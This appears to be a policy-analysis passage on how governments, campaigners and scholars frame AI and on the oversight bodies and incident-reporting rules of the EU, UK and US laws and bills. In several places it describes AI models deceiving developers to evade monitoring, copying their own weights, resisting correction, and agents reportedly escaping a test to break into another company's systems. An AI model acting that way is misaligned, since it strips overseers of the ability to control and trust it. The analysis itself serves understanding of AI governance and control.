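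The 14 strategies were classed by tone as enthusiastic (AI as an opportunity), instrumental (AI as a development tool that needs management) or cautious (AI as something that calls for restraint). They were also rated on how prominent safety was. All 14 strongly emphasized development.

| Tone of the strategy | Low emphasis on safety | Medium or medium-high | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Senegal | Ghana | None |
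| Instrumental | Benin, Mauritania, Zambia | Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Nigeria |
| Cautious | None | South Africa | Morocco |

The two cautious strategies give safety at least medium emphasis, and three of the four enthusiastic ones give it little. The eight instrumental strategies, which describe AI as a tool, range from low to high emphasis on safety. Among these, Nigeria's includes a formal framework for assessing risks, while Benin's contains little on safety.

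These ratings cannot show that tone affects institutions. Iluobe and Selvan judged tone and safety from the same documents, so a strategy with a long chapter on risks would tend to seem more cautious. They report no measure of agreement between coders. They also rated how specific each strategy was about implementation and monitoring, which comes closer to measuring an institution. But 13 of the 14 strategies received the top rating of "substantive", so these ratings vary too little to show whether specificity is related to tone.

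A government can also describe AI differently depending on the occasion. Ethiopia's strategy is instrumental in tone and scores medium-high on safety, but its speeches and statements are enthusiastic and score low. In 2026 Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." He treats delay as the danger, as New Jersey did. A researcher who coded only the speeches would get a different picture of Ethiopian policy from one who coded only the strategy.

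### Three manifestos

Campaigners and investors express stronger views than committees do. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts as examples of sociotechnical imaginaries, the shared visions of the future that Jasanoff and Kim studied in nuclear policy:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction
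- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2022), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities

The comparison covers the same four points in each text: the future it describes, its view of the present social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much it says people can change the outcome. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans and with the wrong goals, to disempower or kill everyone. Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance and treats regulation as an obstacle. DAIR wants communities to decide what researchers build and defends their right to refuse a harmful system.

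Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. That definition is too broad, because it would cover almost any call to action, even a doctor's warning that an infection will spread without antibiotics. DAIR also explicitly rejects the idea that technology follows a set course.

The instrument framing can support opposite demands. Andreessen describes AI as an "intelligence multiplier" for people and concludes that government should not interfere. DAIR, in Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, sees technology as something whose effects depend on who uses it and how. This is also an instrument framing, but DAIR concludes that some systems should never exist. Andreessen's and DAIR's different views of markets and power probably explain this disagreement better than their views of AI.

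Oldenburg and Papyshev also discuss earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, despite having very different political systems and plans for AI. If nearly every government describes AI's spread as inevitable, that description cannot account for the differences between their institutions.

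### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the best-known defence of an instrument framing. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

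Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because an invention affects society in stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from the exam, and law firms need time to find out when they can rely on the model.

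*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, argues that harm occurs when someone uses an AI system, so society has many opportunities to prevent it after the system exists. It also argues that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. For example, an AI agent that pays a company's bills might have badly wrong goals, but it still could not empty the account if the bank capped each payment and required a manager's approval for large ones. According to the guide, many of the limits on AI are outside the system in this way, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

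*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues for resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. To guard against cyberattacks, it proposes paying people who find security flaws and using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids. To guard against biological attacks, it proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

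They oppose what they call extraordinary interventions and give three signs of one: it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses ordinary democratic procedures. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification has to be. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on their scale, while licensing each new model or restricting models that anyone can download ranks high.

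Kapoor and Narayanan's main practical objection to restricting the most advanced AI models is that the restrictions would not hold. The basic techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They estimate that restrictions would delay the spread of these models' capabilities by a few months at most, and that governments would then need ever-stricter controls to get the same effect. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments, and that people should worry about "unchecked capitalism" instead.

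This position does not fit neatly into any of the four versions. On misuse, it is close to the "user's tool" version, because Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions on releases burden the companies that build tools but not the criminals who misuse them. But resilience depends mostly on hospitals, software maintainers, DNA suppliers and public agencies, rather than on users or makers.

Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani restated the position in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) classifies views of AI by how seriously someone takes its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow it down. The three writers take both seriously. In their view, people who believe that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle take only the technology seriously,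 while people who want to protect existing professions and procedures take only the obstacles seriously.

The emphasis has changed since 2025. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they had said little about recursive self-improvement (AI automating the research that produces better AI) because obstacles outside the system would still limit it. Kapoor and colleagues now list measuring progress towards it as the first item on their research agenda, and they call for serious institutional reform. Resilience remains their main remedy, although they describe alignment as part of a "broad portfolio" of defences.

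### The case that advanced AI may escape control

MIRI's *The Problem* makes the opposing argument in steps. Nothing suggests that AI will stop improving at the human level. Companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful and profitable. Developers train these systems instead of programming them line by line, so even when they reward good behaviour, they may not know what goals a system has acquired. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would resist correction and would be able to succeed. MIRI writes, in a line that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote, that keeping humans around "is unlikely to be the most efficient solution" to any problem the AI has.

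Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an early form of the problem has already appeared. In an interview quoted by Prospect, he said, "We're catching our AIs lying," and added that neither their instructions nor the intended purpose of their training called for it. It matters to him that the developers did not choose this behaviour and had to discover it. Critics can reply that engineers find and fix faults in every technology.

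MIRI wants governments to build a global "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. Others who share much of its diagnosis ask for less. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that people might be unable to keep autonomous AI systems with undesirable goals in check. They called on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably".

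These are versions of the created hazard, with identifiable companies as its source. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which carry strict liability.

Calls for a ban also assume that humans have a good deal of control. MIRI thinks nobody could control a superintelligent system, but that governments could prevent anyone from building one. The state committees assumed roughly the opposite. The table applies the New Jersey example's distinction between AI's spread and the behaviour of its systems to four of the positions.

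| Speaker | Can people stop AI's development or spread? | Can people control the systems? | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| State committees | No | Mostly | Adopt AI, with training, risk assessments and human oversight |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They can delay it by a few months | Yes | Resilience |
| DAIR | Yes | It depends on who has power over them | Community control and a right to refuse |
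| MIRI | Yes, if governments act together soon | Not once they are superintelligent | A global off switch |

MIRI and DAIR disagree about almost everything else, but both believe that people can choose not to build a system, and both want that choice to be available. Someone who thought people could neither stop AI's spread nor control its behaviour would have little reason to ask for limits on either. FrameWorks warns about this fatalism. The table covers only a few positions, and researchers chose the manifestos because they were so distinctive, but it suggests that studies of framing should record beliefs about AI's spread separately from beliefs about its behaviour.

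Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with opponents such as MIRI partly about whether outside limits on AI would hold. A bank's payment cap stops a badly designed agent, but MIRI would expect a superintelligent one to deceive the manager or find another way to get the money. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They also argue that if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic controls would do serious damage by concentrating power and leaving society unprepared when the controls failed. MIRI thinks it would be worse to treat AI as normal and be wrong, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

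### Do people choose the framing that suits their plans?

People might have based their proposals on how they describe AI, or they might have chosen the descriptions afterwards to support the proposals. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, attributes some of the competing accounts of AI to hopes of revenue and others to concerns about national security. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also cites several researchers who question the motives and incentives behind claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

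Some critics say that AI companies benefit from warnings about AI. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but predicts terrible results. A warning that a chatbot may soon outwit humanity also promotes the chatbot, because it implies that the chatbot is very capable. Critics also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means turning regulation to their own advantage, for example through a licence that smaller rivals cannot afford.

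Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used both framings at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023. He said AI could go badly wrong and proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, but he also called his company's GPT-4 model "a tool, not a creature". OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, and in 2025 Altman warned senators against requiring government approval before companies release AI systems.

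This record fits better with a company that adjusts its proposals to its circumstances than with a simple theory in which the hazard framing leads a person to support licensing. But the political situation had also changed, because the Trump administration that took office in 2025 was hostile to AI regulation, and a sincere person can decide that a particular scheme would be a mistake. Published statements are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

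Defenders can point out that the warnings draw on ideas older than today's AI companies. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), consider it a scandal that science fiction from the 1990s still shapes the debate. Their criticism weakens the charge that these companies invented the danger to sell products, since it traces the debate to an earlier source. In early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

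Many people who issue warnings also have little to gain from AI sales. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. MIRI's proposed off switch would shut down the most ambitious projects of the companies MIRI supposedly helps. Capture is a plausible motive for supporting a licence that a company expects to receive, but an unlikely one for supporting a ban on that company's main goal.

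These replies are more effective against the charge of capture than against the charge of criti-hype, which does not depend on motive. A researcher with no shares in any AI company can still persuade investors that the technology is more powerful than it is. Whether a warning is hype depends on whether it is true, regardless of the speaker's finances.

The opposite charge is that calling AI "just a tool" also serves companies, because it shifts blame to whoever used it. According to documents published by *Time* in 2023, OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. If the officials accepted this, the heaviest legal duties would fall on those customers. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so his optimism about technology also coincides with his financial interests.

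Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to accuse of serving company interests. They made their names by criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and they see transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who fear superintelligence. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, points out that they oppose only safety laws they consider overly aggressive, and that their argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Critics could still reply that a company would welcome Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to licensing, whatever the two intended.

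They chose their label partly for its effect. In the 2025 guide they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have made clear that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. This shows that they chose words to promote a view they already held, not that they adopted the view to defend a policy.

Their preference for resilience persisted as they paid more attention to self-improving AI, as one would expect if the preference came first. This also has an innocent explanation, since they had said from the start that the case for resilience depended on obstacles outside AI systems, not on slow technical progress. Faster progress therefore gave them no reason to abandon it.

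Existing institutions can influence how officials describe AI without anyone being insincere. Iluobe and Selvan suggest that African governments talk about disinformation, bias and privacy partly because these problems have identifiable victims and fit familiar kinds of regulation. The concentration of power is much harder to turn into a specific rule, so officials have less reason to bring it up. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI companies appeal to the US government because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience requires Congress and many agencies to cooperate.

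The mix of outside participants who informed New Jersey's task force may also have influenced how it framed AI. Of the 35 participants, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues link this kind of imbalance to committees' descriptions of AI as unavoidable, but they did not compare committees with more and less industry involvement, so the link is only a suggestion.

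People's descriptions of AI often don't predict which institutions they prefer, which suggests they don't simply choose descriptions to match those preferences. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also report areas of agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and people may lose control of it.

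The "normal" label can even support heavy regulation. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market for the computing services that AI companies rent. He recommends the rules governments once applied to railways, which would require these three companies to treat customers equally and might break them up. Those rules would cost them far more than a voluntary safety test would.

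Better evidence on motives would have to come from the period before publication. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest interviewing the people involved to learn how ideas about AI reach policymakers. Internal drafts and lobbying records would be more reliable than participants' memories, because they could show whether a company settled on its description of AI before or after deciding which rules it wanted.

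## Oversight bodies and monitoring: what AI laws and mandates set up

Early drafts of several AI laws are public, a kind of record that companies rarely publish. We can therefore check whether lawmakers changed how they described the danger when they changed the powers they were creating. The table compares the main laws and bodies in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with one American bill, as of early December 2026.

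| Law or body | Source of harm | Who is in charge | What companies must report | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | A system that malfunctions, or that someone uses in a sensitive setting such as hiring | National market-surveillance authorities | Deaths, serious damage and breaches of fundamental rights | The same authorities, which can demand documents and sometimes source code |
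| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | The capabilities and reach of the most powerful models | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Serious incidents | The AI Office, which can test a model itself |
| California's SB 53 | Misuse and malfunction of frontier models, including loss of control | Office of Emergency Services, with the attorney general seeking penalties | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody has a specific power to inspect models |
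| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, alongside the attorney general | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | The office monitors compliance and can write further rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | Misuse and loss of control | The science and technology department | Nothing | The institute, if the company agrees |
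| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security risks from American and foreign models | The Department of Commerce | Nothing | The center, if the company agrees |
| US Super Intelligence Force | None specified | The intelligence director, the consumer protection chief and two others | Nothing so far | Nobody so far |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier models that enable mass harm or evade control | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Critical safety incidents, and risks from internal use | Licensed private verifiers, at any time |

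"Frontier" models are the largest ones. The two state laws and the bill all cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

The laws and the bill mostly regulate developers. New York's law exempts companies that only use or build on other people's models, according to the law firm DWT's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Stone's theory of causal stories would predict this if legislators blamed the maker for harm. But *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes another reason to regulate a party, that it can prevent the harm most cheaply. A legislator could regulate developers for that reason without having a view about blame.

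These laws are also unusual, since few of the AI bills that state lawmakers considered in 2025 concern catastrophes. Curl and Rozenshtein report that lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year and enacted almost 150, on subjects as varied as deepfakes and biased decision-making software.

### The EU AI Act's two layers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as product-safety law. The maker of a high-risk system has to assess it, document it and monitor it after sale, much as the maker of a lift or a toy does. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, so the maker of software that sorts job applicants has many more duties than the maker of similar software that sorts holiday photographs.

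General-purpose models have no single purpose, so they did not fit this scheme well. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament and national governments added a second set of duties for the makers of such models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk". Its maker must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. One of the Act's explanatory paragraphs mentions models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

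Each layer has the kind of overseer that its framing would suggest. National product regulators oversee the systems that the Act treats as products, and the new central AI Office oversees the models that it treats as a more general danger. The timing also fits, since the AI Office opened in 2024, after the argument about general-purpose models had begun. But the technology had changed in the same period, and officials could have concluded that product rules needed a supplement simply because one chatbot can do many different tasks, such as writing poems and computer code.

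Commercial interests also shaped the second layer. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect at the time. The final text kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest ones for the largest models.

Legislators added the layer for general-purpose models last, but it came into operation first. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

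### California and New York: one definition, two kinds of agency

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, "unless they are developed with careful diligence and reasonable precaution".

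The legislature combined two of the four framings. It referred to loss of control, which treats AI as a created hazard, but it also wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", which treats AI as the maker's product.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each company writes its own framework and must follow it. The law does not set a maximum level of risk for models.

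Companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The findings about due care count against taking this as a sign that California regards AI as an outside hazard, like the weather. The office also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so legislators may have picked it because its staff already handled reports of computer attacks.

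New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, but the reports go to a financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and extensive amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, the Department of Financial Services now has direct authority over large AI developers as well as financial companies.

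The new arrangement clearly draws on the department's existing methods. Large developers must register, renew their registration every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs, as New York's banks and insurers already pay for their own supervision. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) goes further, proposing that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

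New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later. Registration and incident reporting become compulsory on 1 January 2027.

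### What the drafts lost

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, treated AI much more like a created hazard. It forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also defined "safety incident" broadly. In the text published by the New York State Senate, certain events, such as a model acting autonomously, counted if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt.

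The amended law dropped both provisions. Its new definition of an incident came from California and usually requires an injury. Reports that would have gone to the attorney general now go to the financial regulator. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the change of agency to a wish to align with California. That explains the new definition better than the change of agency, since California had chosen an emergency office to receive reports.

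The legislature also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, companies must describe how they use third parties, but they don't have to be audited. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, according to another Assembly analysis. A state department instead sends the legislature recommendations on that question.

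Lawmakers in both states kept describing AI as a possible source of catastrophe while they removed these powers, so this description cannot explain how strong the final laws are. Pressure from AI companies is an obvious possible explanation, but there were other reasons to narrow the bills. Hochul objected that New York's original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and companies would struggle to follow duties they cannot interpret. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, which gave the states a reason to agree on a modest common standard.

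Not all of the changes weakened New York's law. DWT points out that the regulator gained broad power to make rules, which California's emergency office lacks, and that the law's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days. Officials could use the rulemaking power to restore some of what the negotiations removed.

### New names for the safety institutes

In 2025, officials renamed two existing government institutes, which comes close to a natural test of how vocabulary affects an institution.

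The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI. It renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse.

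"Security" suggests an enemy, so the new name leans towards framing AI as a tool, one used by a criminal. But the institute's research also treats AI as a hazard in itself. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme to fund work on keeping AI systems under control, and that December it published a report on trends in AI that included tests of whether models could copy themselves. The institute kept its staff and its chair, Ian Hogarth, after the name change, and it still has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model.

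The American institute changed more. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology in late 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and included a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" as he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

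Lutnick gave the center new tasks, such as assessing foreign AI systems and opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it kept testing American models for dangers in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. That same month OpenAI said the center's staff had found a way to hijack one of its agents, a flaw the company then fixed. As in Britain, the tests still depended on the company's consent.

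In both countries the wording and some priorities changed while the legal powers stayed the same. Work on bias suffered most. Officials in both countries had dropped it as a priority by the time they announced the new names, so the names probably reflected that decision rather than caused it. A weakness of this test is that neither institute could force companies to cooperate, so there was little legal power for a change of framing to remove.

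### A task force and two bills

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force". He called AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet but outlined no specific powers or form of oversight, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The announcement came days after he met the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

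The leaders of Trump's AI task force come from agencies that look at AI in different ways. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. An intelligence agency looks for threats to the country, while a consumer regulator asks whether a company has deceived or harmed its customers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the task force will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. With so many points of view and no stated powers, the task force could develop in many directions.

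A leader can also create an AI body without adopting the hazard framing, as Trump did with the force. Three weeks earlier, the Associated Press had quoted him calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He presented the force mainly as a way for the United States to lead the technology, which treats AI as an instrument of the nation, much as South Korea's government once treated nuclear power.

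The FRONTIER Act would create an office with much stronger powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It has not become law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

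The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the scheme would work:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses private "independent verification organisations".
2. Each of the largest developers hires one, which can see its unredacted records at any time.
3. The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
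4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.
5. The Secretary can suspend work on the model, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days, renewable, on a full one.

Under this bill, a company could release a model without permission, and the government would step in only if the danger seemed imminent. A developer that ignored an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they do so before anyone can sell the drug.

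Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly because it leaves technical standards to licensed verifiers, who can update them as AI changes. The main difficulty is that each developer would choose and pay the verifier that judges it, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this conflict, the bill would require a verifier to prove its independence from the AI industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

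The idea of private verifiers is older than the current argument about AI. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of the idea recalls developing it with colleagues a decade ago as a way to regulate complex, fast-moving technologies in general. Alarm about frontier AI later gave supporters an opportunity to propose it.

The sponsors also changed their choice of federal office without any obvious change in framing. Their earlier draft would have had companies report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and had the center license the verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By July those jobs had moved to the new Under Secretary.

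CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside reviews in September 2026. Two years earlier, the company had opposed California's main AI safety bill. It may have become more worried about its own models, but it would also benefit from the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents this as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations".

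The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law either. According to a *Reason* article that November, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill closely matches MIRI's position on superintelligence, but the department is a more general idea that FrameWorks had already included in its surveys on AI and bias.

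### What counts as an incident

A regulator that monitors AI through incident reports will learn only about the events its law defines as incidents. If the law treats AI as a product, the regulator would naturally collect reports of defects and injuries in use. If the law treats AI as a hazard that may escape control, the regulator needs reports of dangerous capabilities and near misses, including those before release. The next table applies these definitions to four invented events. A model's "weights" are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model.

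| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system ranks an emergency call as minor, and the caller dies | Reportable under the high-risk rules | Not reportable, unless a frontier model had escaped control | Not reportable, unless a frontier model had escaped control |
| Thieves copy the weights of a released model, and nobody is hurt | Probably not reportable under the Act itself, but reportable under a voluntary code | Not reportable | Reportable |
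| An unreleased model escapes from a test, and nobody is hurt | Probably not reportable, since the Act largely exempts testing before release | Reportable only if it meets three further conditions | Probably reportable as loss of control |
| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The EU's definition of a serious incident closely follows the product framing. It covers any malfunction or other failure of an AI system that leads to death, serious damage, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds events that fit a hazard framing, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer.

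California and New York count the theft of a model's weights as an incident if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control if it causes the same. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, lists both events without requiring death or injury. But it leaves "loss of control" undefined, so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it switched off within an hour.

The state definitions draw on both framings. They name the events feared by people who see AI as an uncontrollable hazard, but they usually require a report only after someone is hurt, as a law on faulty products might. Such a law could produce no reports for years while the dangers it names were growing.

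Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined how far these duties reach into internal testing, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. They found that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it has three conditions:

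- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. This is hard to judge, because a model that breaks a rule in plain sight may only be using every available means to finish its task.
- The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. A test of hacking skills would probably not count as one designed to provoke deception.
- The event must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

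Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. They also find the definition circular. Officials want incident reports to find out whether a system deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, but a company has to report only after someone has answered those questions.

Officials might learn little even from a reportable incident. California's form collects the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the model had, how long the company took to notice the problem and whether there had been earlier warnings. They recommend broader reporting triggers, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure, and powers to investigate.

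With broader triggers, a small state office could receive more reports than it can read, because an AI company may see thousands of odd results in a week of testing. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping most reports brief and periodic and requiring urgent, detailed ones only for the most serious events. This seems workable, though the company would usually be the first to decide which events are serious.

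SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain one other duty that applies to models before release. Large developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. In California a company can set another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. This duty is the clearest sign of the hazard framing in either law, because it doesn't depend on there being a customer or an injury. But Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law sets no minimum standard for an assessment, a company can report less by investigating less.

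A definition can also direct attention towards the machine and away from the company. The fourth category depends on what a model did to its developer, and treats the developer as the victim of deception. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, makes a similar complaint about the phrase "going rogue", which presents an AI agent's autonomy as the cause of a breach and obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. Singh wants outside evaluators to examine a company's decisions as well as its models. A definition based on security failures would come closer to that, because it would depend on what the company had neglected.

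### How the predictions fare

The theories of the policy process made different predictions about which institutions would appear. None of them gets everything right.

| Theory | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Causal stories | California's findings call for care by developers, and its duties fall on them | Britain's institute looks for dangers in developers' models but has no power over developers |
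| Policy image and venue | The EU opened a new office after attention turned to general-purpose models | New York changed which agency receives reports while still describing AI as a catastrophic risk |
| Problem ownership | California made the large AI companies' own safety frameworks compulsory | The FRONTIER Act would let outsiders judge those frameworks |
| Sociotechnical imaginaries | The EU compels companies to cooperate where Britain asks them to | The British and American institutes have similar powers, although their governments describe AI differently |
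| Metaphors | The EU's product-based law largely exempts research before release | An emergency office and a financial regulator receive the same kind of report |
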